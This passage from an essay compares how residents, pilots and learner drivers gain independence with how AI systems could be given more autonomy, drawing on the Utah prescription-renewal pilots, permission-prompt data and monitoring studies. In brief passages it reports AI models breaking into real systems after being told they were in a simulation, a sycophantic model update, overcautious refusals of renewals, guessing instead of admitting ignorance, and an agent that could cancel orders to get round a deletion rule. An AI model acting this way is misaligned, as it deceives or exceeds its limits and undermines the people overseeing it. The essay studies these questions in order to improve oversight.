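Utah had already tried a similar arrangement with an AI system from the company Doctronic, which renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has physicians review renewals in advance for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. They then check 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no score that the system must reach before moving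 to the next stage. A flight instructor, by contrast, would consider how well a student lands, as well as how many landings the student has completed, before allowing a solo flight.

In practice, Doctronic's system advanced slowly. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that physicians were still in the loop after seven months. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two accepted the renewal. The 97% figure could not have been lower than the 91%, because a second opinion could turn an objection into an acceptance but not the reverse. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent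 review. A better test would have physicians judge a mix of renewals by the system and by human doctors, without knowing which were which.

These pilot programs also select their cases. The same office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that the list of medicines excludes controlled drugs, injections and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. Outside experts had several more removed. The memo adds that nobody can yet describe the safety of such renewals with confidence, partly because of an "unknown self-selection bias in users". People with complicated illnesses may prefer to see a doctor. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites data showing the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. If it did not complete the difficult requests, its record reflects easy cases, much like the records of the residents in the table.

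In Utah, several parties share responsibility for loosening supervision. The state grants permission, and the company employs the physicians who check the system. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the fact, and called for the pilot's suspension. The state's memo proposed deleting a claim in Doctronic's terms of service that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". In the acne pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids the company to exclude liability for physical harm in its terms. Keeping that liability gives a company that profits from lighter supervision a reason to loosen it carefully.

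### What a clean record proves

Suppose physicians find no errors among Nolla's first 100 patients. If the system errs in a fraction *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* cases in a row without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, which is very close to 3/*n*.

After 100 cases without an error, the 95% upper limit on a system's error rate is about 3%, and after 500 it is about 0.6%. A system with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. The true rate may be far lower. But a system that gets one case in 100 wrong still has a 37% chance of completing 100 cases without an error, so passing the first stage doesn't show that a system is very good, though the stage can catch a bad one.

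Whether a 0.6% error rate is good enough depends on how much harm an error causes. Three errors in 500 patients may be acceptable if the wrong acne cream causes a few weeks of irritation, but the same rate would be alarming if the errors caused strokes.

The record is also unlikely to be free of errors. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. Four disagreements in 100 cases would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 9% if each counted as an error, although a physician who disagrees with the system isn't always right.

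The formula assumes that physicians catch every error. If they catch half, the limits double, to 6% after 100 cases and 1.2% after 500. In Anthropic's experiment with programmers, only 13.6% refused a plainly dangerous command. Physicians reviewing prescriptions are probably much more careful, but if they caught errors at that rate, the limit after 100 apparently clean cases would be about 22%. Someone could measure what share of errors physicians catch by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the review and removing them before they reach a patient.

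The first patients may also not include rare cases. If one patient in 200 has a skin condition that the system always mistakes for acne, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 100 patients has it, and an 8% chance that none of the first 500 does. This is a bigger risk with software than with a group of doctors, who would probably not all make the same mistake.

Sampling finds rare errors very slowly. If Doctronic's system handled 1,000 renewals a month and got one in 1,000 dangerously wrong, a physician checking 5% of them would find such an error once every 20 months on average, and the agreement lasts only 12 months. By the last stage, the state will therefore depend on pharmacists and patients to notice serious problems. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* noted after about three months that neither the company nor the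 public had reported a serious safety incident, but physicians were still authorising every request at that point.

### When a new version replaces the old one

Critics of staged independence for AI can object that an AI system may change overnight. A resident who did well in May is the same person in June, with a little more experience, but a company can replace the model inside its product between one patient and the next. The product's clean record may then belong to a model that is no longer in use.

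OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, without changing the product's name. It withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its usual tests and a trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off.

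Small adjustments can matter too. Doctronic's system declined to renew in 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of these refusals too cautious. One of the company's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Out of 100 requests, that could add about nine approvals to the existing 72. More than a tenth of all approvals would then be of a kind the earlier version had always refused, so its record of approvals would provide no evidence about them.

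The best reply is that software is also much easier to re-examine than a person. A surgeon can't repeat last year's 500 operations, but a developer can run a new model on 500 stored cases in a few hours. If the new and old versions disagree on 12 of them, a physician only has to read those 12. The company can also keep using the old version until the new one has passed.

This works well for a system that receives a photograph and a completed form. It works less well for one that asks its own questions, because a new version might ask different ones and the stored answers would no longer fit. Old cases also can't reveal problems with patients unlike any seen before, and as OpenAI discovered, a new version can get worse at something the tests don't measure. After a major change, it would be sensible to go back to approving every case in advance, but for fewer patients than the first time if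 the new version does well on the stored cases.

### From one task to another

The other main objection is that success at one task predicts success at the next less reliably for AI than for people. An attending who has seen a resident repair hernias neatly has some reason to expect neat stitching in other operations. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan showed that people make similar inferences about language models, and that these can mislead them.

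Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) examined a related failure in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They asked models to explain a concept and then to use it. One model correctly explained a scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, but when asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme. A person who can give that explanation can nearly always hear the rhyme too. Newer models probably make this kind of mistake less often.

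Doctors' skills are also uneven, and medical educators partly address this by applying ten Cate's levels to single tasks. A student pilot's permission covers one type of aircraft partly for the same reason. Nolla's acne pilot program is equally narrow. Even a perfect result would not show the state whether the system can prescribe for eczema, and the company would need a new agreement to try.

Doctronic's long list of medicines makes this harder. With 250 patients and about 190 medicines, physicians would see little more than one patient per medicine on average. If five of those patients took a particular blood thinner and all five renewals were correct, the 95% upper limit on the error rate for that drug would be about 45%. Nonalgorithmic describes the first stage as covering 250 requests in each group of medicines. That would be far stricter than the 250 patients in the agreement and might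 help explain why the stage took so long.

The state has also started to treat some drugs separately. In its memo, it proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it wanted the system to ask about signs of bleeding before every renewal and pass the request to a physician if the patient reported any. It also wanted patients to see a physician after about 90 days. Doctronic hopes to add some injected medicines to the list once it has shown that the system is safe. Its existing record would be weak evidence for adding them, because the company initially excluded those medicines for safety reasons.

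Counting cases by task is practical when a system repeats one kind of task many times. But nobody will collect 100 reviewed cases of each task for a general office agent, which may answer a complaint, correct a spreadsheet and book a flight in one morning. For such an agent, it makes more sense to base independence on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily it could be reversed.

### Levels of autonomy for agents

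Several researchers have proposed scales of autonomy for agents. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that the user has:

1. Operator: the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: the user and the agent share the planning and the execution, and either can take the lead.
3. Consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for expertise or preferences.
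4. Approver: the agent works alone but asks for approval when it is stuck or about to do something risky.
5. Observer: the user can watch and stop the agent, but has no other part in the work.

Nolla's system doesn't fit these levels neatly, because its user is the patient and its supervisor is a physician. If we treat the physician as the user, the physician is an approver in the first stage and close to an observer in the later ones. But in the first stage the physician approves every prescription, while the fourth level, the approver's, assumes that the agent knows which of its actions are risky enough to ask about, which is a lot to assume of an agent with no track record.

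Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a designer's choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can still ask for approval at every step. Surgeons make the same distinction when they use the Zwisch scale, since a cautious attending may keep a skilled resident at the "active help" level. Unlike ten Cate's scale, the agent scale does not specify what an agent must do to move up a level.

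Without such a rule, people tend to grant more independence out of habit. Claude Code users, for example, turn on full auto-approval more often as they complete more sessions, without having counted the agent's errors on each kind of task.

Feng and colleagues also suggest "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy an agent may have in a given setting. These certificates could use both limits from the student pilot's logbook. Each would name one version of the agent and the tasks it may perform, and would lapse after a fixed time or when the developer changes the model. The certifying body would also have to publish how many cases it checked and who chose them, because 500 cases without errors are much weaker evidence if the developer picked easy ones.

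## Whether the learner asks for help

During a student's first solo flight, the instructor on the ground can't see the instruments and may learn of a problem only if the student reports it by radio. An attending surgeon asleep at home similarly depends on the resident to call. Each time supervisors grant more independence, they see less of the work and rely more on the learner to recognise trouble, stop and report it truthfully.

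A learner may fail to notice a problem, decide not to call for help, or call and describe the problem wrongly. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally the night after an operation, and their blood pressure starts to fall. One resident blames the painkillers and doesn't notice anything is wrong. Another suspects bleeding but gives fluids and waits for morning to avoid waking the attending. A third calls, but says the patient is responding to fluids when the pressure is already falling again. In all three cases, the attending doesn't come in. Better training or an alarm might have helped the first resident, while the second needed a reason to call. The attending would need another source of information, such as the patient's chart, to catch the third resident's mistake.

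### Eighty critical events

*Communication practices on 4 Harvard surgical services* (2009) has the best figures on residents who don't call the attending. The researchers listed critical events, such as a cardiac arrest or a transfer to intensive care, and asked residents on randomly chosen surgical services whether any had happened and whether the attending had heard about them. Residents had not told the attending about 26 of 80 events (33%). They discussed the other 54 with the attending, who changed the plan in 18 of them (33%).

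If attendings would have changed the plan as often in the cases they never heard about as in the ones they did, about nine of those 26 patients missed a change in their care. The real number is probably lower, because residents were presumably more willing to call about the worse cases. Changing the plan also doesn't always improve care.

Residents thought a call was necessary for the patient's safety in only 19 of the 80 events, but they made 54 calls, so at least 35 were calls they considered unnecessary for safety. These totals don't show how well residents judged when they needed help, because the 18 discussions that changed the plan could all have been about the 19 events that residents did think needed a call.

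The study also relied on residents to report the events, so it mostly measures failures to call and would have missed problems that a resident never recognised or preferred to hide. Attendings might find more by visiting patients, because they can then see the patient without relying on the resident's account. When attendings visited at weekends, they changed the resident's plan 46% of the time, but they visited on only 42% of the weekend days that the researchers checked.

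### Asking for help from the person who grades you

The residents said every attending they contacted was receptive. Caprice Greenberg, a surgeon who worked on the research, concluded that the attendings were not the obstacle. She said in MDedge's *Explicit Guidelines Improve Resident-Attending Communication* that residents either "felt unempowered to call" or thought calling wasn't necessary.

Interviews suggest why they might feel that way. Jansen, Stalmeijer and colleagues, in *An act of performance*, asked 18 residents in Amsterdam how they decide whether to seek help. The subject was so sensitive that some residents said they never asked for help, and the interviewer began by talking about "checking" or "consulting" instead. Residents put the patient's safety first, but they also wanted to seem credible and able to work independently, because the supervisors they asked would later assess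 them. Junior residents wanted reassurance that their decisions were right. Senior residents felt they should need less reassurance, and one warned that a reputation for indecisiveness "will stick to you".

Residents can avoid some of this risk by asking someone other than their supervisor. For *Preserving Professional Credibility* (2009), Kennedy and colleagues observed medical teams for 216 hours and then conducted 36 in-depth interviews. Jansen and colleagues recount that Kennedy's team found residents took questions to nurses and fellow residents to protect their standing with supervisors. This can work well if the nurse or fellow resident knows the answer, but it can also delay the call to the attending.

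*Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a synthesis of earlier research, found that trainees ask for help more readily when supervisors are approachable and say clearly when to call. Supervisors who complain about a call discourage the trainee from calling again, though perhaps only when the trainee is unsure whether to call.

This is compatible with the Harvard residents' report that attendings were always receptive, because the residents could only describe the attendings they had called, and they may have avoided the ones they expected to be annoyed. Fear and misjudgement are also hard to separate, since a resident who dreads calling has a motive to decide that the call isn't needed.

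### Calls that leave nothing to decide

The four hospitals then agreed on a list of events that always required a resident to call, at any hour, and printed it on a pocket card. MDedge reports that the list includes cardiac arrest, transfer into or out of intensive care, an unplanned blood transfusion, and a medication error that needs treatment. Residents must also call if they are simply concerned, or if a nurse or another doctor asks them to, so the resident is no longer the only person who decides.

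*A Policy-based Intervention for the Reduction of Communication Breakdowns* (Arriaga, Elbardissi and colleagues, 2010) reports that the share of critical events residents didn't pass on to an attending fell from 33% to 2% (one event in 47) after the intervention. Contact with an attending still changed the plan in about a third of cases, which suggests that the extra calls weren't mainly about trivial matters.

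A fall this large is very unlikely to be chance, but the study had no comparison hospitals, and the card came with training and reminders. The first audit relied on residents' own reports. If the second did too, residents may have been less willing to mention events they hadn't called about, because not calling now broke a rule. The share of weekend patients whom no attending had visited for more than 24 hours also fell, from 61% to 33%. Underreporting by residents is a less likely explanation for that result, since in the earlier study the researchers checked visits by interviewing patients and reading their charts.

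The card may have worked more by changing what a call implied about residents than by informing them, since they already knew that a cardiac arrest is serious. Once the hospital requires the call, making it no longer suggests that the resident can't cope. CRICO, the insurer that brought the hospitals together, gives the main message in its *Surgery Algorithm* as "if you have to check the card, call the attending." In CRICO's *July Safety Salute*, Michael Zinner, one of the surgical chiefs behind the card, says it makes clear that communication is both welcome and expected.

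Other hospitals have similar rules. UCSF's *When to Notify An Attending* tells surgical residents to call the attending about every death, "even if expected", so they don't have to judge whether a death was surprising enough to report. Penn Medicine separates events that need an immediate call, such as an unscheduled return to the operating room, from changes that the attending should usually hear about within an hour.

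A rule about calling can't fix the other two failures, missing a problem and describing it inaccurately. Suppose residents recognise 90% of serious problems and describe 90% of those they call about accurately. If they call about 67% of the problems they recognise, as at the Harvard hospitals before the card, the attending gets an accurate account of 54% of all serious problems (0.9 × 0.67 × 0.9). If they call about 98%, this rises to 79%. Even if they called about every problem they recognised, it would only reach 81%.

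### What Claude Code stops to ask

An AI agent can also stop and ask for help. In its February 2026 study of how people use agents, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that the gap widened as tasks became harder. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

These questions matter most on hard tasks because people are less involved in those tasks. Among agents that other companies had built on Claude, a person had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

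Claude also classified the reasons why Claude Code stopped, in a sample of 500,000 turns:

| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer the user a choice of approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

An agent that lacks a password has little choice but to ask for it. Asking about a vague request is more impressive, because the agent could have picked one meaning and carried on. But few of these reasons for stopping resemble the events on the Harvard card. None involves the agent finding its own mistake or seeing signs of damage, although the remaining 8% may include such stops.

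Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as its planning mode may affect the figures. The comparison with human interruptions doesn't show whether Claude Code asks often enough, because a person and the agent could miss the same problem. The Harvard researchers knew which events should have led to a call, so they could count the calls residents didn't make. A developer could likewise plant 80 problems in test tasks, such as a missing backup or two contradictory instructions, and count how many the agent reports.

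Asking also takes time. If a question takes two minutes of the user's time and a wrong guess takes an hour to repair, asking is worthwhile whenever the agent has more than a one-in-30 chance of guessing wrong. An agent that is right 95% of the time in such situations should therefore still ask. To apply this rule, an agent must be able to estimate fairly accurately how likely it is to be wrong.

### Admitting to not knowing

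*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from the AI comparison firm Artificial Analysis, gives some evidence about this. It consists of factual questions and measures what models do when they don't produce the right answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. The questions have answers, so the test doesn't measure whether models recognise impossible ones.

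The rates vary widely between models. When OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October 2026, the figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4%.

The 59% is a share of the questions GPT-6.2 Astra didn't answer correctly, not of all questions. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means that it gives about 24 wrong answers and admits in some form to not knowing the other 16. A rate of 4% means that it gives one or two wrong answers. The measure leaves out lucky guesses because they count as correct.

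A model that gives more right answers can also give more wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test in October, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it was wrong on about 22 questions in 100. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies about 59 right answers and fewer than five wrong ones per 100 questions. Someone who can check answers quickly might prefer the more accurate model. A supervisor who will act on the answers unchecked is probably better off with the one that more often declines to answer instead of guessing.

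When a model gives a wrong answer, it may have had no sign of the error, like the resident who blamed the painkillers, or it may have had some sign that it left out of its answer. The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that the second happens at least sometimes, since people were better at judging answers when the wording reflected the model's confidence.

The way developers test a model can make it less likely to ask for help, as fear of a bad assessment can for a resident, even though the model has no career to protect. Artificial Analysis (2025) blames tests that reward right answers but don't penalize wrong ones. On such a test, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess scores −0.6 on average, and guessing beats admitting ignorance only when the chance of being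 right is above 50%.

The rate can also change a lot from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The rate was later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but Artificial Analysis had changed the test's questions by then, so the newer model isn't necessarily worse.

These figures all come from factual questions, but an agent can also go wrong in other ways while working. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of security tests in which its models had broken into real outside systems after being told they were in a simulation. The models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and continue with the task. Reminding them of their limits was much less effective once they had taken a few more steps.

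### A trigger card for agents

Rules that require a call should therefore suit agents at least as well as residents, provided that something other than the agent enforces them. A resident can leave the card in a pocket, and an agent can fail to follow a rule it received at the start of a long task. But if the software that connects the agent to the shop's database holds every deletion until the shopkeeper replies, the agent can't skip the call even if it decides the call is unnecessary. Claude Code already has one such rule, which makes it go back to asking a person after its checking model has blocked it repeatedly. Utah has proposed another, under which Doctronic's system would pass patients who report bleeding to a physician.

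The shopkeeper could adapt the hospital's list:

| A resident must call about | The shop's agent would stop for | What would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| An operation or other invasive procedure | A change to the live website or database | The software that controls access |
| A medication error that needs treatment | Damage to orders outside its task | A comparison with the latest backup |
| A nurse's request to call | An objection from a separate checking model | The checking model |
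| The resident's own concern | Doubt about what the shopkeeper wants | Only the agent |

Nobody can enforce the last rule from outside, so it depends on the agent's judgement. This matters because many mistakes don't involve a forbidden or unusual action. The agent that used a single fly to represent the whole group would not have triggered any of the first three rules. An agent may also cause the same harm in a way that isn't on the list. If the shopkeeper requires the agent to call before deleting any order, it could mark all the orders as cancelled instead. A rule about the result, such as requiring a call whenever more than ten orders change, covers both deletions and cancellations.

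Anthropic argues against laws or standards requiring a person to approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and has an interest in people using them with few interruptions, but its finding that users approve nearly all permission prompts supports the argument. The argument is weaker against a rule that covers only a short list of serious events. The Harvard card didn't require residents to call before every injection, and an attending who received that many calls would probably have stopped paying attention to them.

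The wording of a call also matters, because a misleading summary may lead someone to approve the wrong thing. An attending has to rely partly on the resident's description over the phone, but software can automatically attach the evidence to an agent's question. Before approving a "clean-up of duplicate orders", the shopkeeper could see that it would delete 340 orders, 12 of them paid for that morning. The agent can still misstate its reasons, but the shopkeeper can see that something is wrong without relying on them.

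## What exhausts supervisors, and how much one person can watch

A call for help is useful only if the person who receives it can still pay attention. Supervisors can lose that ability in several ways. People call nearly all of them tiredness, but they have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Four kinds of strain

Vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare events the longer they watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth published a paper on it in 1948. It typically affects people who watch for a long time while little happens, whereas mental fatigue comes from having too much to take in or too many decisions to make.

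Approval fatigue comes from repetition and can affect someone who isn't tired. A person who has approved forty harmless prompts expects the next one to be harmless too, and is usually right. Burnout takes much longer to develop. The World Health Organization, as quoted by The Open University, attributes it to chronic stress at work. People with burnout feel exhausted, become distant from their job or cynical about it, and feel less effective.

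| Strain | What brings it on | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Long watches in which little happens | Shorter watches, or an alarm that does the watching |
| Mental fatigue | Too much information or too many decisions | Rest, and fewer things to decide |
| Approval fatigue | Many prompts that turn out to be harmless | Fewer prompts, kept for actions that matter |
| Burnout | Months or years of stress at work | Changes to the job, such as its hours, pay or workload |

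Suppose the shopkeeper has been approving an agent's commands all afternoon and takes a break. If they were missing things because their attention had drifted or they had too much to think about, they will probably do better afterwards. If they were approving out of habit, the break won't help much, because they still know the next prompt will almost certainly be harmless.

### Strain in the three trades

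Flight instructors come closest to describing the strain of supervision itself. Australian Aviation's *Air Safety — Instructor Stress* (1994) reports on research among instructors in New South Wales. Over 90% of the less experienced ones found it very stressful to judge how far to let a struggling student go before taking over, especially close to the ground. More than half also found it very stressful to send a student to a senior instructor for a check, because a poor performance would reflect on their teaching. The article gives no sample size, so the 90% may represent a few dozen people or fewer.

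The same instructors had many complaints unrelated to watching students. Their pay was poor or irregular, and they had little job security. Most said they did at least an hour of unpaid work on the ground for each hour of flying. Some felt pressure to fly in poor weather or to exceed the limits on their working hours.

*Job stress and burnout in collegiate flight instructors*, Kirschner's doctoral study using a survey and two focus groups, similarly lists long hours, low pay and the tension between teaching difficult manoeuvres and keeping the flight safe. The instructors who thought their work took the most effort had also been teaching the longest. This seems to conflict with the Australian finding that novices were under more stress. Perhaps experienced instructors worry less about when to take over but still find a day of teaching hard work.

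More recent research mostly attributes instructors' exhaustion to the way flight schools organise the job. For *Themes Related to Work Induced Fatigue and Burnout Among Certified Flight Instructors*, Rahman, Fala and Reenders (2025) held focus groups at three college flight schools. They traced instructors' fatigue and burnout to rigid schedules, money worries and the lack of a career path. Students had noticed their instructors' fatigue and lapses in teaching. A New Zealand master's thesis, *Flight and duty times of flight instructors in general aviation*, connects low pay with long hours. American rules limit an instructor to eight hours of flight training in any 24, but the duty and rest rules that protect airline crews don't apply to flight schools.

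High turnover among flight instructors is poor evidence that supervision wears them out. *Reframing the Flight Instructor’s Role* (Rodrigues, 2025) points out that many take the job to build up the flying hours that airlines require. They leave as soon as an airline will hire them. AOPA's *Can you afford not to pay your CFIs more?* attributes the shortage of instructors to airlines hiring at higher wages. A 2013 rule increased the hours a new airline pilot needs without making teaching less stressful, and some interviewees in a report described by the Flight Safety Foundation said that college instructors stayed longer afterward.

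The evidence on driving instructors is thinner. A Turkish study, *Driving Instructors’ Job Satisfaction, Work Stress, Burnout and Accidents*, linked instructors' stress and burnout to accidents through errors and lapses in driving. It offers little evidence on whether burnt-out instructors are slower to notice a learner's mistake. A Latvian thesis on 110 driving-school instructors, *Autoskolas instruktoru izdegšanas sindroma pazīmju saistības ar paškontroli un stresa pārvarēšanas stratēģiju*, found that aggressive and impulsive ways of coping with stress accounted for 43% of the variation in burnout. Those habits may lead to burnout, but burnout may also make instructors more short-tempered. Neither study separates the effort of watching learners from the rest of the job.

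It is even harder to separate the effects of teaching from those of other work among surgeons. Attendings who teach also operate, answer calls at night and keep records, so a high rate of burnout among them would not show that teaching was the cause. Researchers would have to compare surgeons who do similar work with and without residents. Some of those with residents might be less burnt out because they enjoy teaching. Short-term exhaustion is easier to connect with supervision. The obstetrician Klasen interviewed, who let a trainee try a method she had never seen, wondered afterwards whether she had been too tired to object.

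### Eleven driving examiners on monitoring

In September 2018, eleven Dutch driving examiners spent about two hours discussing how people could keep control of automated cars (Heikoop, Calvert and colleagues, 2020, *A Practitioner's View of Driver Training for Automated Driving From Driving Examiners*). They said that monitoring candidates was very demanding and took extensive training, and they didn't think everyone could be trained to do it. They unanimously advised against relying on drivers to monitor an automated car.

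Few people are better placed than these examiners to know what such monitoring is like. But they have some reason to describe their own work as difficult, and eleven colleagues agreeing in one room is weaker evidence than eleven separate answers would be. Heikoop and colleagues also worked from minutes and the lead author's memory, and they present their conclusions as an interpretation of the examiners' opinions.

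The examiners recommended abolishing levels 3 and 4 of the industry's scale of driving automation because they expected these levels to give drivers more and more monitoring to do. On the standard definitions, their complaint better fits level 2, which is already on sale in systems such as Tesla's FSD Supervised. A level 2 driver must watch the road constantly, while a level 3 driver can look away until the car asks them to take over.

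Monitoring can also be harder work than it feels. Heikoop and colleagues cite Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee, who found that drivers perceived less workload when the car drove itself, even though monitoring it took more mental effort than driving by hand. Drivers who judge by how they feel may therefore keep watching for too long.

Driving examiners have an advantage over someone watching a machine that is working correctly, because a candidate gives them plenty to do. Dutch examiners assess how candidates drive independently, carry out special manoeuvres and judge situations, so they have to keep making decisions even when the drive is faultless. The eight driving assessors in the simulated self-driving car at least had to keep talking, whereas someone watching an agent's commands scroll past has nothing to do until one of them is wrong.

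### The "brain fry" survey

Checking AI's work can also exhaust people by giving them too much to do. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), a Harvard Business Review article by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, reports a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers and defines brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Of the workers who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). They described a buzzing feeling or mental fog, headaches and slower decisions.

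ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* reports that the figure was 26% in marketing and 18% in software development. In legal departments it was 6%. Programmers were among the earliest heavy users of agents, so if supervising agents were the main cause, I would expect their figure to be the highest.

Workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* describes directly overseeing agents as the strongest source of strain. But Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, gives reading and interpreting a language model's text as an example of high oversight, and an agent completing administrative tasks as an example of low oversight. By that description, the figures apply to closely checking any AI's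 work, and handing a task to an agent could even reduce the strain.

In the survey's best-known result, workers felt more productive with two AI tools than with one, and most productive with three. Perceived productivity fell with four or more. The Decoder reads too much into this when it calls three simultaneous tools "the limit". People who use four tools may have more varied or more chaotic jobs, and nobody measured what they produced. The number of tools is also a poor measure of how many agents someone watches at once, since a programmer can run ten agents inside one tool, and an office worker can use four tools once a day each.

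People with brain fry reported 39% more major errors and 33% more decision fatigue, and 34% of them intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others. These are also self-reports, and someone who feels overwhelmed may remember more of their mistakes. The survey questioned people only once, so we can't tell whether AI exhausted them or already overloaded people turned to more AI. The question about brain fry also named AI as the cause, and workers might well say yes to a similar question about meetings. Without such a comparison, it is hard to know whether 14% is a lot.

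Most of the researchers work for Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on introducing AI. The firm has little to gain from exaggerating how much AI tires people, but it may benefit if employers conclude that better management is the answer. The remedies the researchers favour include redesigned roles and training.

Workers who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had 15% lower burnout scores, which supports treating mental fatigue and burnout separately. The same technology could leave someone mentally tired by late afternoon and still make the job more bearable over a year.

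### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is better evidence on approval fatigue because it recorded what people did. A research vendor hired the 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Approving the planted command did no harm because the software changed only the displayed text.

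Besides the overall results (testers refused 13.6% of the commands and the automatic check blocked 89%), Anthropic gives the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the automatic check had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Six is a small number, but the difference in rates suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to spot. A person who approves prompts in the usual way therefore adds very little to a good automatic check.

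Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check did equally well throughout. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The later group may include more people who click through prompts quickly, which may explain some of the drop.

The 17% is more surprising, because it means that even testers who had seen few prompts approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Fatigue from the session therefore can't be the main explanation. These testers may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work, or not understood the command, or not cared.

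People with a stake in the code would surely be more careful, but they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the automatic check. The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them somewhat more careful, unless they assumed that a test must be safe.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in auto mode, and says business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. An outside vendor recruited the testers and recorded their answers. But the commands were all clearly dangerous, and an agent's real mistakes are often more ambiguous, so the experiment is stronger evidence that people miss dangerous commands than that the check would catch 89% of them in practice.

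The company's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so they may have picked manual approval for riskier work.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems in live use. This makes sense if people catch more than one dangerous command in seven when they review an important change instead of clicking through prompts. People reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions, which suggests that the two kinds of review differ. Plans appear less often, usually before much work has been done, and in language a person can follow.

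Frequent prompts can also lead people to turn them off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Each extra prompt may therefore make the others less useful by bringing users closer to turning them all off.

### Why the instructor in the car is different

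A driving instructor has a strong reason to pay attention, because a crash would hurt the instructor too. The paid testers risked nothing. The shopkeeper is in between, since a bad command could make the shop lose its orders but won't injure anyone. Making the consequences more personal might improve reviewing, but it would not be enough by itself, because the flight instructors at LaFayette and Truckee were risking their lives and still acted too late.

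How often something goes wrong probably matters as much. If a learner needs correcting every two minutes, the instructor speaks up 30 times an hour and has good reason to expect another mistake. But if one agent command in 1,000 is dangerous and a person is asked to approve 100 a day, they will see a dangerous one about once every ten working days. By then they will have approved hundreds of harmless commands, which teaches them to approve without reading.

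The driving instructor also doesn't have to remember to look, because they feel the car brake and see the junction coming. A person overseeing an agent can leave its window hidden behind another one for an hour. When the agent asks something, they have to work out what it has been doing before they can answer sensibly.

### Supervising more than one

Driving and flight instructors supervise one learner at a time because mistakes develop within seconds and the instructor has to be within reach of the controls.

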